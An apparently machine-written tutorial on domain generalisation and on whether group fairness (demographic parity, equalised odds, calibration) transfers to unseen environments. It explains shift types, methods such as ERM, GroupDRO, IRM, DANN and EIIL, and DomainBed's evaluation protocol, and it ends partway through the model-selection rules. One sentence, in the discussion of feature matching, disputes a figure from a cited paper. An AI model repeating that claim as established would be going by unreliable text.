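# Domain generalisation benchmarks, and whether group fairness holds in unseen environments

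## Background: unseen environments and group fairness

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on labelled data from several environments so that it predicts well in an environment that supplied no data. These environments, called domains, may be hospitals, countries, cameras or image styles. The training data come from source domains, and the new environment is the target domain. Developers ordinarily test a model by splitting one collection of records at random, training on most of them and counting the errors on the rest. This gives an in-distribution score, because the training and test examples come from the same places in the same proportions. An out-of-distribution score, measured in a target domain, can be far lower. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced the DomainBed test suite, cites several medical systems that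 were trained on one hospital's data and did not work at other health centres.

Suppose a diagnostic model has passed its tests in one set of hospitals, and another hospital wants to use it. That hospital needs to know whether the model will be as accurate there, and whether it will be as fair, in the sense that its errors fall as evenly on women and men, or on old and young patients, as they did before. Simple arithmetic shows that the model can remain as accurate without remaining as fair.

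Overall accuracy can stay the same in a new environment while a gap opens between groups. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from its source hospitals, and on the same number of each from a target hospital. In the source hospitals it is right for 85% of each group, which means 150 errors per group. In the target hospital it is right for 90% of the men and 80% of the women, which means 100 errors for men and 200 for women. The total is 300 errors in 2,000 patients both times, so overall accuracy stays at 85% even though the groups now differ by 10 percentage points. Accuracy can also fall without opening a gap, for example if it drops to 75% in both groups.

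Overall accuracy hides the gap because it averages the group accuracies, weighted by group size. Reporting results for each group separately fixes this. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026), which concerns a clinical algorithm for heart failure, does this by computing the average loss (a numerical penalty for wrong predictions) within each group as well as over all patients.

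### Domains, and what data the developer has from them

Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, define a domain as a joint probability distribution $P_d(X, Y)$, where $X$ is the input (a chest X-ray, say), $Y$ is the label (pneumonia or not) and $d$ is the index of the domain. One hospital's records are then a sample from that hospital's distribution. Fairness also involves a sensitive attribute $A$, such as sex, age band or race, so *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey of the field, treats a domain as the joint distribution $P_d(X, A, Y)$. Anyone checking a model's fairness needs to know $A$, even if the model doesn't use it as an input.

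Domain generalisation is easily confused with two related problems. In one of them, unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer also has unlabelled data from the target during training, such as X-rays from the new hospital without the diagnoses. The developer can see how the new images differ and adjust the model to them but, as Muandet and colleagues point out, someone must repeat the adjustment for every new target, which takes time that a clinic may not have. In domain generalisation, one model has to work on every new target without being adjusted.

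The other related problem is subpopulation shift, where the domains stay the same but their proportions change. If the source is a mixture $P_S = \sum_d p_d P_d$, the target is a mixture $P_T = \sum_d q_d P_d$ of the same domains with different weights. For example, a model might be trained on 90% city patients and 10% rural patients, then used where the split is even. Its training data includes rural patients, though perhaps too few. WILDS, a benchmark built from shifts recorded in real use, includes both domain generalisation and subpopulation shift problems, and a good score on one type is weak evidence about performance on the other.

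This research began with two papers from 2011. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to tell which of twelve well-known image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, even though the makers of most of these collections had aimed for variety. They also trained car classifiers on each of six collections. On average, these scored 53.4% on the collection they were trained on and 27.5% on the other five. Training on Caltech-101 gave both the highest score on the same collection, 96.9%, and the largest drop, to 26.7% on the others. In *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott formalised the problem. They tested their method on blood cell data, where measurements vary from patient to patient and an expert has to mark the lymphocytes, a type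 of white blood cell, by hand for each one. They trained on 10 patients and tested on 25, using each new patient's unlabelled cells as an extra input at prediction time. Their method misclassified 2.29% of the test cells, compared with 2.32% for a single classifier trained on the pooled data. Muandet and colleagues (2013) called the problem "domain generalization" and proposed a method for finding a transformation of the inputs that makes the training domains similar while preserving information about the label. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) later adopted this name for the 2011 problem.

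Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the simplest method, pools all the training data and minimises the average error. A margin of 0.03 percentage points over ERM, on 25 patients, is negligible.

All of these methods need an assumption that links the target to the source, because nothing in the training data rules out a hospital where every label is reversed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this assumption as an invariance, a statistical property that holds in both the training domains and the target, and note that methods differ in which invariance they assume. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the domains themselves are random draws from one larger distribution, so a new domain, such as a new patient, comes from the same process as the earlier ones. Their bound on the error contains terms that shrink only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training domains, so collecting more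 records from the same hospitals does not reduce those terms.

### How a target can differ from the source

A distribution shift is any difference between the source and target distributions. The 2024 survey and *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of facial images, sort shifts into five basic kinds. The table gives them in a strict form, with $S$ for source and $T$ for target.

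| Shift | What changes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $P_S(X) \neq P_T(X)$, while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same | A bank opens a branch in a richer district. Its applicants have higher incomes, but people with the same finances repay at the same rate as before. |
| Label | $P_S(Y) \neq P_T(Y)$, while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same | Influenza is common in January and rare in July, with the same symptoms in both months. |
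| Demographic | $P_S(A) \neq P_T(A)$ | A clinic beside a university has younger patients than a clinic beside a retirement home. |
| Concept | $P_S(Y \mid X) \neq P_T(Y \mid X)$ | Borrowers with a given income and debt repay in a boom and default in a recession. |
| Correlation | $P_S(Y \mid A) \neq P_T(Y \mid A)$, while $P(A)$ stays the same | Women smile more often than men in one photo album, and equally often in another. |

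The literature defines these shifts more loosely. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* defines covariate shift by the change in $P(X)$ alone, whereas Blanchard and colleagues add that $P(Y \mid X)$ must stay fixed. If $P(Y \mid X)$ is fixed, a sufficiently good model of it remains correct in the target, and errors come from regions of $X$ where the model had few examples or fitted badly. If $P(Y \mid X)$ can change, even a perfect model of the source can be wrong in the target. Under label shift, the survey also discusses classes that appear only in the target, such as a disease that no training hospital had recorded. This is a different problem from a change in how common the known diseases are.

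Correlation shift is the least consistently defined. The survey calls it dependence shift and lists two versions: $P(Y \mid A)$ changes while the group sizes stay fixed, or $P(A \mid Y)$ changes while the label frequencies stay fixed. Lin and colleagues require only that the joint distribution of $Y$ and $A$ change. Under this broader definition, every demographic shift is also a correlation shift, because changing the group sizes changes the joint distribution. The narrower definition separates the two, which helps when diagnosing a failure.

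It is useful to split a domain into factors:

$$P_d(X, A, Y) = P_d(A)\; P_d(Y \mid A)\; P_d(X \mid Y, A)$$

Environments can differ in group sizes, in the frequency of each label within a group (its base rate), and in what the inputs look like for people of a given group and label. A new hospital will usually differ in all three, since it has different scanners, a different mix of ages and different disease rates. This is a compound shift. Experiments that change one factor at a time are easier to interpret, but such isolated changes are harder to find in practice.

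Demographic shift is the simplest kind to produce artificially. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) reweights the rows of two standard datasets, Adult Income (census records) and COMPAS (records used to predict reoffending), until the groups have the desired proportions. This requires no new data and no change to the model. But when only the group sizes change, a fixed model's error rate within each group cannot change. In the invented hospital, a move from equal numbers to 80% men would raise overall accuracy from 85% to 88% and leave the 10-point gap between men and women unchanged. In the survey's own, more extreme example of demographic shift, one group is missing from the source data altogether. The source data then can't be used to measure how the model treats that group, so its fairness in the target is unknown at the outset.

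### Measures of group fairness

Group fairness compares averages across demographic groups. Individual fairness instead requires that similar people receive similar predictions, and counterfactual fairness depends on whether a prediction would change if the person's sensitive attribute were different. Most distribution-shift experiments report group fairness measures.

Let $\hat{Y} = f(X)$ be the model's prediction, with 1 for a positive one ("ill", "grant the loan"), and let $A$ be 0 or 1. Every probability below belongs to one domain $d$, so each measure has one value in the source and another in the target. The demographic parity gap is the difference in how often the two groups receive a positive prediction:

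$$\Delta^{\mathrm{DP}}_d = \left| P_d(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1) - P_d(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) \right|$$

The true label does not appear in it. A model can have a gap of zero here and be wrong about everybody. To bring in the truth, compare the groups among people who have the same true label $y$:

$$\delta_d(y) = \left| P_d(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) - P_d(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) \right|$$

For $y=1$, this is the difference in true-positive rates (the share of ill people whom the model detects), and for $y=0$, the difference in false-positive rates (the share of healthy people whom it flags). Equalised odds requires both differences to be zero, and a common single measure of it is the larger of the two, $\max\{\delta_d(0), \delta_d(1)\}$. Some papers average them instead, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. Equal opportunity uses only $\delta_d(1)$. The abbreviation "EO" means equalised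 odds in the 2024 survey but the comparison restricted to $Y=1$ in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*.

Worst-group accuracy drops the comparison and reports how the model does for the group it serves least well:

$$\min_{a} P_d(\hat{Y} = Y \mid A = a)$$

In the invented example, it falls from 85% to 80%. Some benchmarks form the groups by combining the sensitive attribute with the label or the domain, which gives more groups and usually a lower minimum.

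Calibration by group applies to models that output a probability $s(X)$ and not just a yes or no. It requires that

$$P_d(Y=1 \mid s(X)=p, A=a) = p \quad \text{for every score } p \text{ and group } a$$

Among women to whom the model gives a 20% risk, 20 in 100 should turn out to be ill, and the same should hold for men. A doctor who acts on the score relies on this property, regardless of any gaps in error rates. Fairness measures can conflict when base rates differ between groups, so calling a model "fair" or "unfair" means little without naming the measure used.

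These measures can differ widely in the invented hospital. Suppose that half the men and half the women are ill, and that the 100 errors among the men are 50 missed cases and 50 false alarms. If the 200 errors among the women also split evenly, the model flags 50% of each group, so the demographic parity gap is zero and the equalised odds gap is 10 points. If instead all 200 errors are missed cases, the model flags only 30% of the women, and the demographic parity gap is 20 points. The gap in true-positive rates is then 30 points, since the model detects 90% of the ill men and 60% of the ill women. In both cases, accuracy is 90% for men and 80% for women.

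A model can also have no fairness gap and still be useless. If an illness affects 2 in 100 patients in every group, a model that never predicts it is 98% accurate in each group and has no demographic parity or equalised odds gap, but it misses every patient who has the illness. This is a good reason to report precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the true-positive rate) beside the fairness figures, as *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* does for its rare outcomes.

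Fairness transfers when a gap below some tolerance $\varepsilon$ in the source stays below $\varepsilon$ in the target. Whether it does depends on the measure as much as on the model. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines the case where only the base rates within groups change. Suppose a model detects 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, in both sexes. In a hospital where half of the women and half of the men are ill, it flags 50% of each group. In a second hospital, where only 20% of the women but still half of the men are ill, it flags 26% of the women and 50% of the men. The equalised odds gap is zero in both hospitals, but the demographic parity gap rises from zero to 24 percentage points.

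## The training methods that benchmarks compare, and their use for fairness

Most domain generalisation methods train the same kind of network and differ in the quantity they minimise. The network has two parts, $f = w \circ \varphi$. A featuriser $\varphi$ turns the input into a list of numbers, the features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. Let $R_d(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P_d}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$ be the average loss in domain $d$. If $n_d$ of the $n$ training records come from domain $d$, ERM solves

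$$\min_f \sum_{d=1}^{N} \frac{n_d}{n}\, R_d(f)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) does not use the domain labels, so a hospital that supplies 90% of the records has 90% of the weight in training. ERM works well if the features that predict the label in the pooled data also predict it in the target domain.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a small regression problem where it doesn't:

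$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Here $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. In a medical version, $X_1$ might be exposure to a pollutant, $Y$ lung damage, and $X_2$ the dose of a drug that doctors prescribe for the damage. The two training domains have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. With equal amounts of data from each, ERM predicts $\frac{1}{16}X_1 + \frac{15}{16}X_2$, because the dose closely tracks the damage. If a new hospital keeps its prescriptions elsewhere and records every dose as zero, the model's prediction falls to $\frac{1}{16}X_1$, a sixteenth of the exposure.

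### Worst-case loss and equal losses

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) minimises the loss in the worst domain:

$$\min_f \max_{d} R_d(f)$$

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) aim for a model that does well on any mixture of the training groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is never higher than the loss on the worst group. GroupDRO therefore minimises the worst group's loss, which makes it suited to subpopulation shift, where the proportions of the groups change.

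GroupDRO doesn't help in the regression problem. The noisier domain's loss is at least as high as the other domain's for any coefficients, so GroupDRO fits the noisier domain and gives the dose a weight of $\frac{20}{21}$, slightly more than ERM does. More generally, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a GroupDRO solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the domain losses, so reweighting the hospitals can't remove a misleading input that helps in all of them.

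GroupDRO also has a weakness with large networks. A network that fits every training record has almost no loss in any group, so GroupDRO has nothing to rebalance. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to predict hair colour, and the groups were combinations of hair colour and gender. ERM and GroupDRO both reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group when trained to convergence with ordinary settings. With a much stronger penalty on large network weights, which stopped the networks from fitting every training record, GroupDRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%.

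Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced, penalises differences between the domain losses:

$$\min_f \sum_{d=1}^{N} R_d(f) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_N(f)\big)$$

V-REx penalises differences in loss between the source domains because the target may lie further along the direction in which they already differ. If the losses in two hospitals are 0.2 and 0.3, a target one step beyond the second would have a loss of 0.4. Equal losses would remove that trend. To equalise them, V-REx may have to make the model worse in its best domain, and it can't distinguish a domain that the model has fitted badly from one where the outcome is inherently harder to predict. In the regression problem, for example, predicting from exposure alone gives losses of 10 and 20, while predicting from the dose alone gives a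 loss of 1 in both domains. A strong variance penalty therefore favours the dose, which is the wrong input.

### One classifier that is optimal in every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every training domain:

$$\min_{\varphi, w} \sum_{d} R_d(w \circ \varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_d(\bar{w} \circ \varphi) \ \text{ for all } d$$

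For the usual losses, this means that people with the same features have the same expected outcome in every domain, so $\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid \varphi(X) = h]$ does not depend on $d$. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) rewrites the problem as ERM over only the models that satisfy this condition. In the regression problem, the best coefficient for exposure alone is 1 in both domains, while the best coefficient for the dose alone is 0.952 in one and 0.976 in the other. IRM therefore correctly keeps exposure and drops the dose.

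Solving the constrained problem exactly would require a separate optimisation for every domain at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty, and benchmarks run this version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\varphi} \sum_{d} \Big[ R_d(\varphi) + \lambda \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R_d(w \cdot \varphi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

The featuriser now produces the prediction itself, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. If scaling the output slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some domain, that domain's gradient with respect to $w$ isn't zero, so the penalty is positive.

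The guarantees for IRM are narrow. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem covers only linear models and needs many sufficiently varied domains. With ten inputs and a representation of rank two, for example, it needs more than thirteen, whereas the datasets in DomainBed have between three and six. For a non-linear setting, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a model that has a tiny penalty and matches the ideal invariant model on nearly all the training data, yet behaves like ERM on nearly all of a target that is far enough from the sources. IRM also has nothing to contribute under pure covariate shift, because $P(Y \mid X)$ is already the same in every domain and so the raw input satisfies IRM's condition.

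### Features that do not reveal the domain

Another family of methods makes the features look alike across domains. CORAL (correlation alignment) adds a penalty on differences in their means $\mu_d$ and covariance matrices $C_d$:

$$\sum_{d < d'} \Big( \| \mu_d - \mu_{d'} \|^2 + \| C_d - C_{d'} \|_F^2 \Big)$$

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the distributions more fully. It maps the features into a much larger space through a kernel $k$ (a similarity function) and measures the distance between the domain averages there:

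$$\mathrm{MMD}(d, d') = \big\| \mathbb{E}_d[k(\varphi(X), \cdot)] - \mathbb{E}_{d'}[k(\varphi(X), \cdot)] \big\|$$

With a Gaussian kernel, this distance is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical.

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) have the same aim but no fixed distance. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, add a second classifier $c$, the adversary, which learns to predict the domain from the features. With $L_{\mathrm{dom}}$ for the adversary's loss, the objective is

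$$\min_{\varphi, w} \max_{c} \; \sum_d R_d(w \circ \varphi) - \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{dom}}(c \circ \varphi)$$

A gradient reversal layer sits between the featuriser and the adversary. It passes the features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the same training step that improves the adversary also makes the features less informative about the domain. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), a survey, notes that this adversarial objective is prone to vanishing gradients, which leave the featuriser with hardly any signal to learn from.

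Ganin and colleagues designed DANN for domain adaptation and justify it with a bound on the target error. The bound is the sum of the source error, a measure of how well a classifier can tell source from target, the error of the best single classifier for both domains, and terms for sample size. In domain generalisation, DANN's adversary can compare only the training domains, so it does not directly reduce the distance to an unseen target.

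Matching feature distributions across domains can also be the wrong goal. Arjovsky and colleagues take a source in which half the labels are positive and a target in which 90% are. If the features have the same distribution in both, the model must predict "positive" equally often in both. A model that is perfect in the source therefore predicts "positive" for 50% of the target, so at least 40% of its predictions there are wrong and its accuracy is at most 60%, not the 20% given in the paper. In the regression problem, every linear combination of exposure and dose has a different variance in the two domains, so a linear featuriser could match the distributions only by discarding both inputs.

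Class-conditional DANN (C-DANN) avoids the problem with label frequencies by matching $P_d(\varphi(X) \mid Y = y)$ separately for each label. Ill patients' features should then have the same distribution at every hospital, and so should healthy patients' features. This fails if one hospital's ill patients are sicker than another's, because any feature that measures severity then has a different distribution among the ill at each hospital. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for discrete inputs with noisy labels, almost any change in $P(X)$ rules out every informative representation for C-DANN, even though the raw input satisfies IRM's condition.

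Weight averaging adds no penalty to ERM's objective. The developer trains with ERM, saves the network's weights $\theta_k$ at several points in a run, or from several runs with a common starting point, and uses the mean $\bar{\theta} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \theta_k$. The method relies on the saved networks lying in one broad region of low loss, and on such regions being less sensitive to changes in the data. It starts from a strong baseline, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found carefully tuned ERM hard to beat.

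### Demographic groups in the place of domains

In all these objectives except ERM's, $d$ is a label that divides the training records. A developer can replace it with the sensitive attribute $A$, so that the records are divided by sex, for example, rather than by hospital. At the end of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues suggested treating groups as environments, but they named no fairness criterion. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, worked out which criterion corresponds to which method.

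| Method | Condition with $A$ in place of the domain | Fairness property |
|---|---|---|
| DANN, MMD | $\varphi(X)$ independent of $A$ | Demographic parity |
| C-DANN | $\varphi(X)$ independent of $A$, given $Y$ | Equalised odds |
| IRM | $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \varphi(X), A] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \varphi(X)]$ | Group sufficiency |
| GroupDRO | Smallest possible $\max_a R_a(f)$ | Lowest worst-group loss |
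| V-REx | $R_0(f) = R_1(f)$ | Equal loss in each group |

The first two rows follow because the prediction $\hat{Y} = w(\varphi(X))$ depends only on the features. If the features have the same distribution for men and women, so do the predictions, which is demographic parity. If the features have the same distribution only for men and women with the same true label, the predictions have the same distribution for those men and women, which is equalised odds.

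CORAL gives a weaker result, since it matches only means and covariances. Suppose half of the men score 0 and half score 2, while 80% of the women score 0.5 and 20% score 3. Both groups have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, but a model with a threshold of 1.5 flags 50% of the men and 20% of the women.

Group sufficiency, the fairness criterion relevant to IRM, means that the outcome is independent of the group once the score is known. If the classifier is optimal on the features, its score is $s(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \varphi(X)]$. IRM's condition makes this the right probability for both men and women, so the score is calibrated in each group. IRMv1 enforces a weaker condition. With the usual cross-entropy loss, where $\varphi(X)$ is the log-odds of the score, the gradient it penalises in group $a$ is $\mathbb{E}[(s(X) - Y)\,\varphi(X) \mid A = a]$. This is a single average per group, so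 overestimates of risk for some women can cancel underestimates for others. Creager and colleagues also cite a result that ERM with a convex loss tends towards group sufficiency without any constraint, though the proof does not extend to neural networks.

GroupDRO's effect on fairness depends on how the developer defines the groups. If the groups are men and women, a worst-group error of at most $\varepsilon$ keeps their accuracies within $\varepsilon$ of each other, but detection rates can still differ widely when the illness is rare. Sagawa and colleagues define each group by both the attribute and the label. If the error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ in each of the four resulting groups, every true-positive rate is at least $1 - \varepsilon$ and every false-positive rate is at most $\varepsilon$, so the equalised odds gap cannot exceed $\varepsilon$.

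Choosing a method therefore means choosing a definition of fairness, and the definitions conflict. The earlier model, which detects 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones in both sexes, satisfies equalised odds, the definition that C-DANN targets. But in the hospital where half of the men and 20% of the women are ill, 90% of the men it flags are ill, compared with 69% of the women it flags, so the model violates group sufficiency. Creager and colleagues add that some unfairness comes from the choice of label or from how the data were collected, and a new training objective may not be able to reverse it.

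### Inferring the groups when nobody has recorded them

To use any of these constraints, the developer must know $A$ (or $d$) for every training record, and privacy rules or cost may prevent that. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), Creager and colleagues' method, constructs a division of the data from the errors of an ordinary model. It has three steps:

1. Train a reference model $\tilde{\varphi}$, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
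2. Give each record $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, with two environments and random starting values. Adjust these probabilities to make the IRM penalty of the frozen model as large as possible, that is, to maximise $\sum_e \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} \frac{1}{n} \sum_i q_i(e)\, \ell(w \cdot \tilde{\varphi}(x_i), y_i) \big\|$. Then draw a definite environment for each record.
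3. Train a new model from scratch on the two environments, with IRM or GroupDRO.

Colored MNIST, a standard test for IRM, shows why this can work. The task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is low (0–4) or high (5–9), and a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. The digit's colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the target. ERM learns to rely on colour. For a model that does so, the split that most violates IRM's condition puts the images whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Red images are then always labelled "high" in the first environment and "low" in the second, so IRM has to ignore colour. Among images of one colour, the average label (0 or 1) differs by 0.1 between the benchmark's training domains and by 1 between the two environments in this split.

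The table gives Creager and colleagues' results in per cent. The last column gives results for the same final learner when it is trained with the true domain or group labels.

| Test | ERM | EIIL | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, target accuracy | 13.8 | 68.4 | 65.5 |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 60.3 | 78.7 | 84.6 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 61.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 |
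| Adult-Confounded, target accuracy | 31.1 | 78.8 | not reported |

Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the task in CivilComments is to predict the toxicity of online comments. For Adult-Confounded, the fairness test, Creager and colleagues resampled US census records so that 94% of the men and 6% of the women have a high income in the training data, and reversed the percentages in the target data. A model that predicts income from sex therefore does badly on the target data. IRM scored 17.6% with randomly chosen environments, so the inferred split into environments matters.

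Some of these results deserve less weight. "Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" used target data to help choose each method's settings on Adult-Confounded. On CivilComments, it chose them by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels, and the resulting reference model gave every comment the same prediction. With that reference model, EIIL amounts to GroupDRO with toxic and non-toxic comments as the two groups, so its gain, though real, doesn't come from discovering hidden demographic groups.

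EIIL also depends on the reference model learning the spurious feature. When Creager and colleagues reduced the share of wrong labels in Colored MNIST below 10%, ERM learned the digit's shape instead of its colour. The inferred environments then discouraged the final learner from using shape, so EIIL failed while plain ERM did well. On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better with a reference model trained for one pass through the data, probably because networks learn the background first. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) later combined EIIL with a method that learns from domains one after another, and reported mostly better accuracy on Colored MNIST, even with only one training domain to divide.

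### Invariance across hospitals and fairness across patients

A developer who runs these methods in the usual way, with hospitals as the domains, gets none of the fairness properties in the table of criteria, because the constraint applies to the domain $d$ rather than to the group attribute $A$ that fairness concerns.

Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group is ill. In both hospitals, a model detects 90% of ill men and 60% of ill women, and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients of each sex. For simplicity, the model's only feature is its yes-or-no prediction.

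| | Either hospital | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 42.5% | 50% | 35% |
| Ill patients flagged | 75% | 90% | 60% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Flagged patients who are ill | 88.2% | 90% | 85.7% |
| Unflagged patients who are ill | 21.7% | 10% | 30.8% |
| Wrong predictions | 17.5% | 10% | 25% |

Every row of the table is the same across hospitals, so the model meets the conditions of DANN, C-DANN, IRM and V-REx, and GroupDRO has no worse-performing hospital to concentrate on. Yet men and women differ on every row except the false-positive rate, so the model violates demographic parity, equalised odds and group sufficiency. Better overall accuracy might narrow these gaps, but the invariance penalties don't reward narrowing them. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) found no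 method that was fairer than ERM at the same overall performance in a clinical benchmark where the base rates differed by gender.

Replacing hospitals with groups in the objective doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose the second hospital reverses the pattern, so that the model detects 60% of its ill men and 90% of its ill women. Each hospital still has the figures in the first column, and so do men and women when pooled over both hospitals, with 75% of the ill detected in each group. The model would satisfy constraints across hospitals and constraints across groups, even though each hospital has a 30-point gap in true-positive rates, in opposite directions. The developer would have to compare all four combinations of hospital and sex to detect these gaps, and a third hospital could still have a different one.

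## Running a held-out-domain test with DomainBed

Researchers can't test a model in every environment it may meet, so they take a dataset with several known domains, keep one out of training and test the model on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote the DomainBed software to run this test in the same way for every method. Earlier papers had each used their own datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings, so a reported gain might have come from any of these rather than from the method. The first version, from 2020, compared nine methods, and the version in their ICLR 2021 paper compared fourteen. The two versions give slightly different numbers for the same methods, so a quoted score should include the year of the version it came from.

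### The seven datasets

All seven datasets are image classification tasks.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains | What differs between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 70,000 | 2 | 3 | How often a digit's colour agrees with its label |
| Rotated MNIST | 70,000 | 10 | 6 | Angle of the digit, from 0 to 75 degrees |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | 4 | Source collection (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007) |
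| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | 4 | Style (photo, art, cartoon, sketch) |
| Office-Home | 15,588 | 65 | 4 | Style (art, clip art, product picture, photo) |
| Terra Incognita | 24,788 | 10 | 4 | Location of the camera that photographs wild animals |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | 6 | Style (clip art, infographic, painting, quick drawing, photo, sketch) |

In six of the seven datasets, changing the domain alters what the images look like but probably not which label is right, so a sketch of a dog is still labelled "dog". In Colored MNIST, the relation between image and label changes, so a red digit is usually "high" in one domain and usually "low" in another. In the earlier table's terms, Colored MNIST has concept shift and the others are closer to covariate shift. No method should be expected to do equally well on both kinds of shift.

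The datasets also differ in how realistic they are. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why anyone would expect a network to recognise cartoons after seeing only photographs, when it is easy to collect and label a few cartoons. They suggest medical images from different hospitals as a better test. Of the seven datasets, Terra Incognita comes closest to such a test, since a biologist who sets up a new camera has a new background and no labels.

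### From one hidden domain to 45,900 networks

With PACS as the dataset and sketches as the target, DomainBed first splits each of the four domains at random into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%). It trains models on the large parts of photos, art and cartoons. The small parts are for choosing between models. The final score comes from the large part of the sketches.

The software then trains 20 networks for each method, each with randomly drawn hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust. Some hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and batch size, apply to every method, while others are specific to one. For IRM, the 2021 version draws the penalty weight from between 0.1 and 100,000. A model selection rule picks one of the 20 networks, and that network's accuracy on the large part of the sketches is the result for that target. The procedure is repeated with photos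 as the target, then art, then cartoons, and the score for PACS is the mean of the four results.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz run the whole study three times, with new hyperparameters, starting weights and splits each time, and report the mean and its standard error. Many earlier papers repeated only the training, with hyperparameters already fixed. Their error bars therefore left out the variation from the random hyperparameter search, and a method could win because its search happened to draw a good configuration.

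The full test takes a lot of computing. The seven datasets have 31 domains, so testing nine methods with 20 settings and three repeats means training 31 × 9 × 20 × 3 = 16,740 networks. The first version required 45,900, presumably because one of the selection rules needs extra networks. The 2021 version required 58,000.

Three further choices affect the scores. On every dataset except the digit ones, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz start from ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, whereas many earlier papers used the smaller ResNet-18. They also randomly crop, flip and recolour the training images. For Rotated MNIST, they give each domain its own digits. The usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits six times, so every test digit also appears in the training data at another angle.

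### Three rules for choosing one model out of twenty

In ordinary machine learning, the developer holds out some data and picks the model that does best on it. In domain generalisation, the developer has no data from the target domain with which to make that choice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that any way of selecting a model without target data rests on an assumption about how the target relates to the source domains, so a method without a selection rule is incomplete.

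Write $f_h$ for the model trained with setting $h$ on all $N$ source domains, $V_d$ for the small part of domain $d$, and $\mathrm{Acc}(f; V)$ for the accuracy of $f$ on $V$. *Training-domain validation* pools the small parts of the sources:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_h \mathrm{Acc}(f_h;\, V_1 \cup \dots \cup V_N)$$

It costs nothing extra, and it assumes that the target resembles the sources closely enough for the same model to be best in both.

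*Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* rehearses the real test inside the sources. For each setting, it trains $N$ additional models, each without one source domain, and averages their accuracies on the domains they did not see:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{N} \sum_{d=1}^{N} \mathrm{Acc}(f_h^{-d};\, d)$$

The best-scoring setting is then used to train a final model on all $N$ domains. This method assumes, as Blanchard and colleagues did, that source and target domains are drawn from one larger distribution. A practical weakness is that the scores come from models trained on one domain fewer than the final model. In a dataset with three or four domains, leaving one out removes a large share of the variety.

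*Oracle selection* uses labelled data from the target:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_h \mathrm{Acc}(f_h;\, V_T)$$

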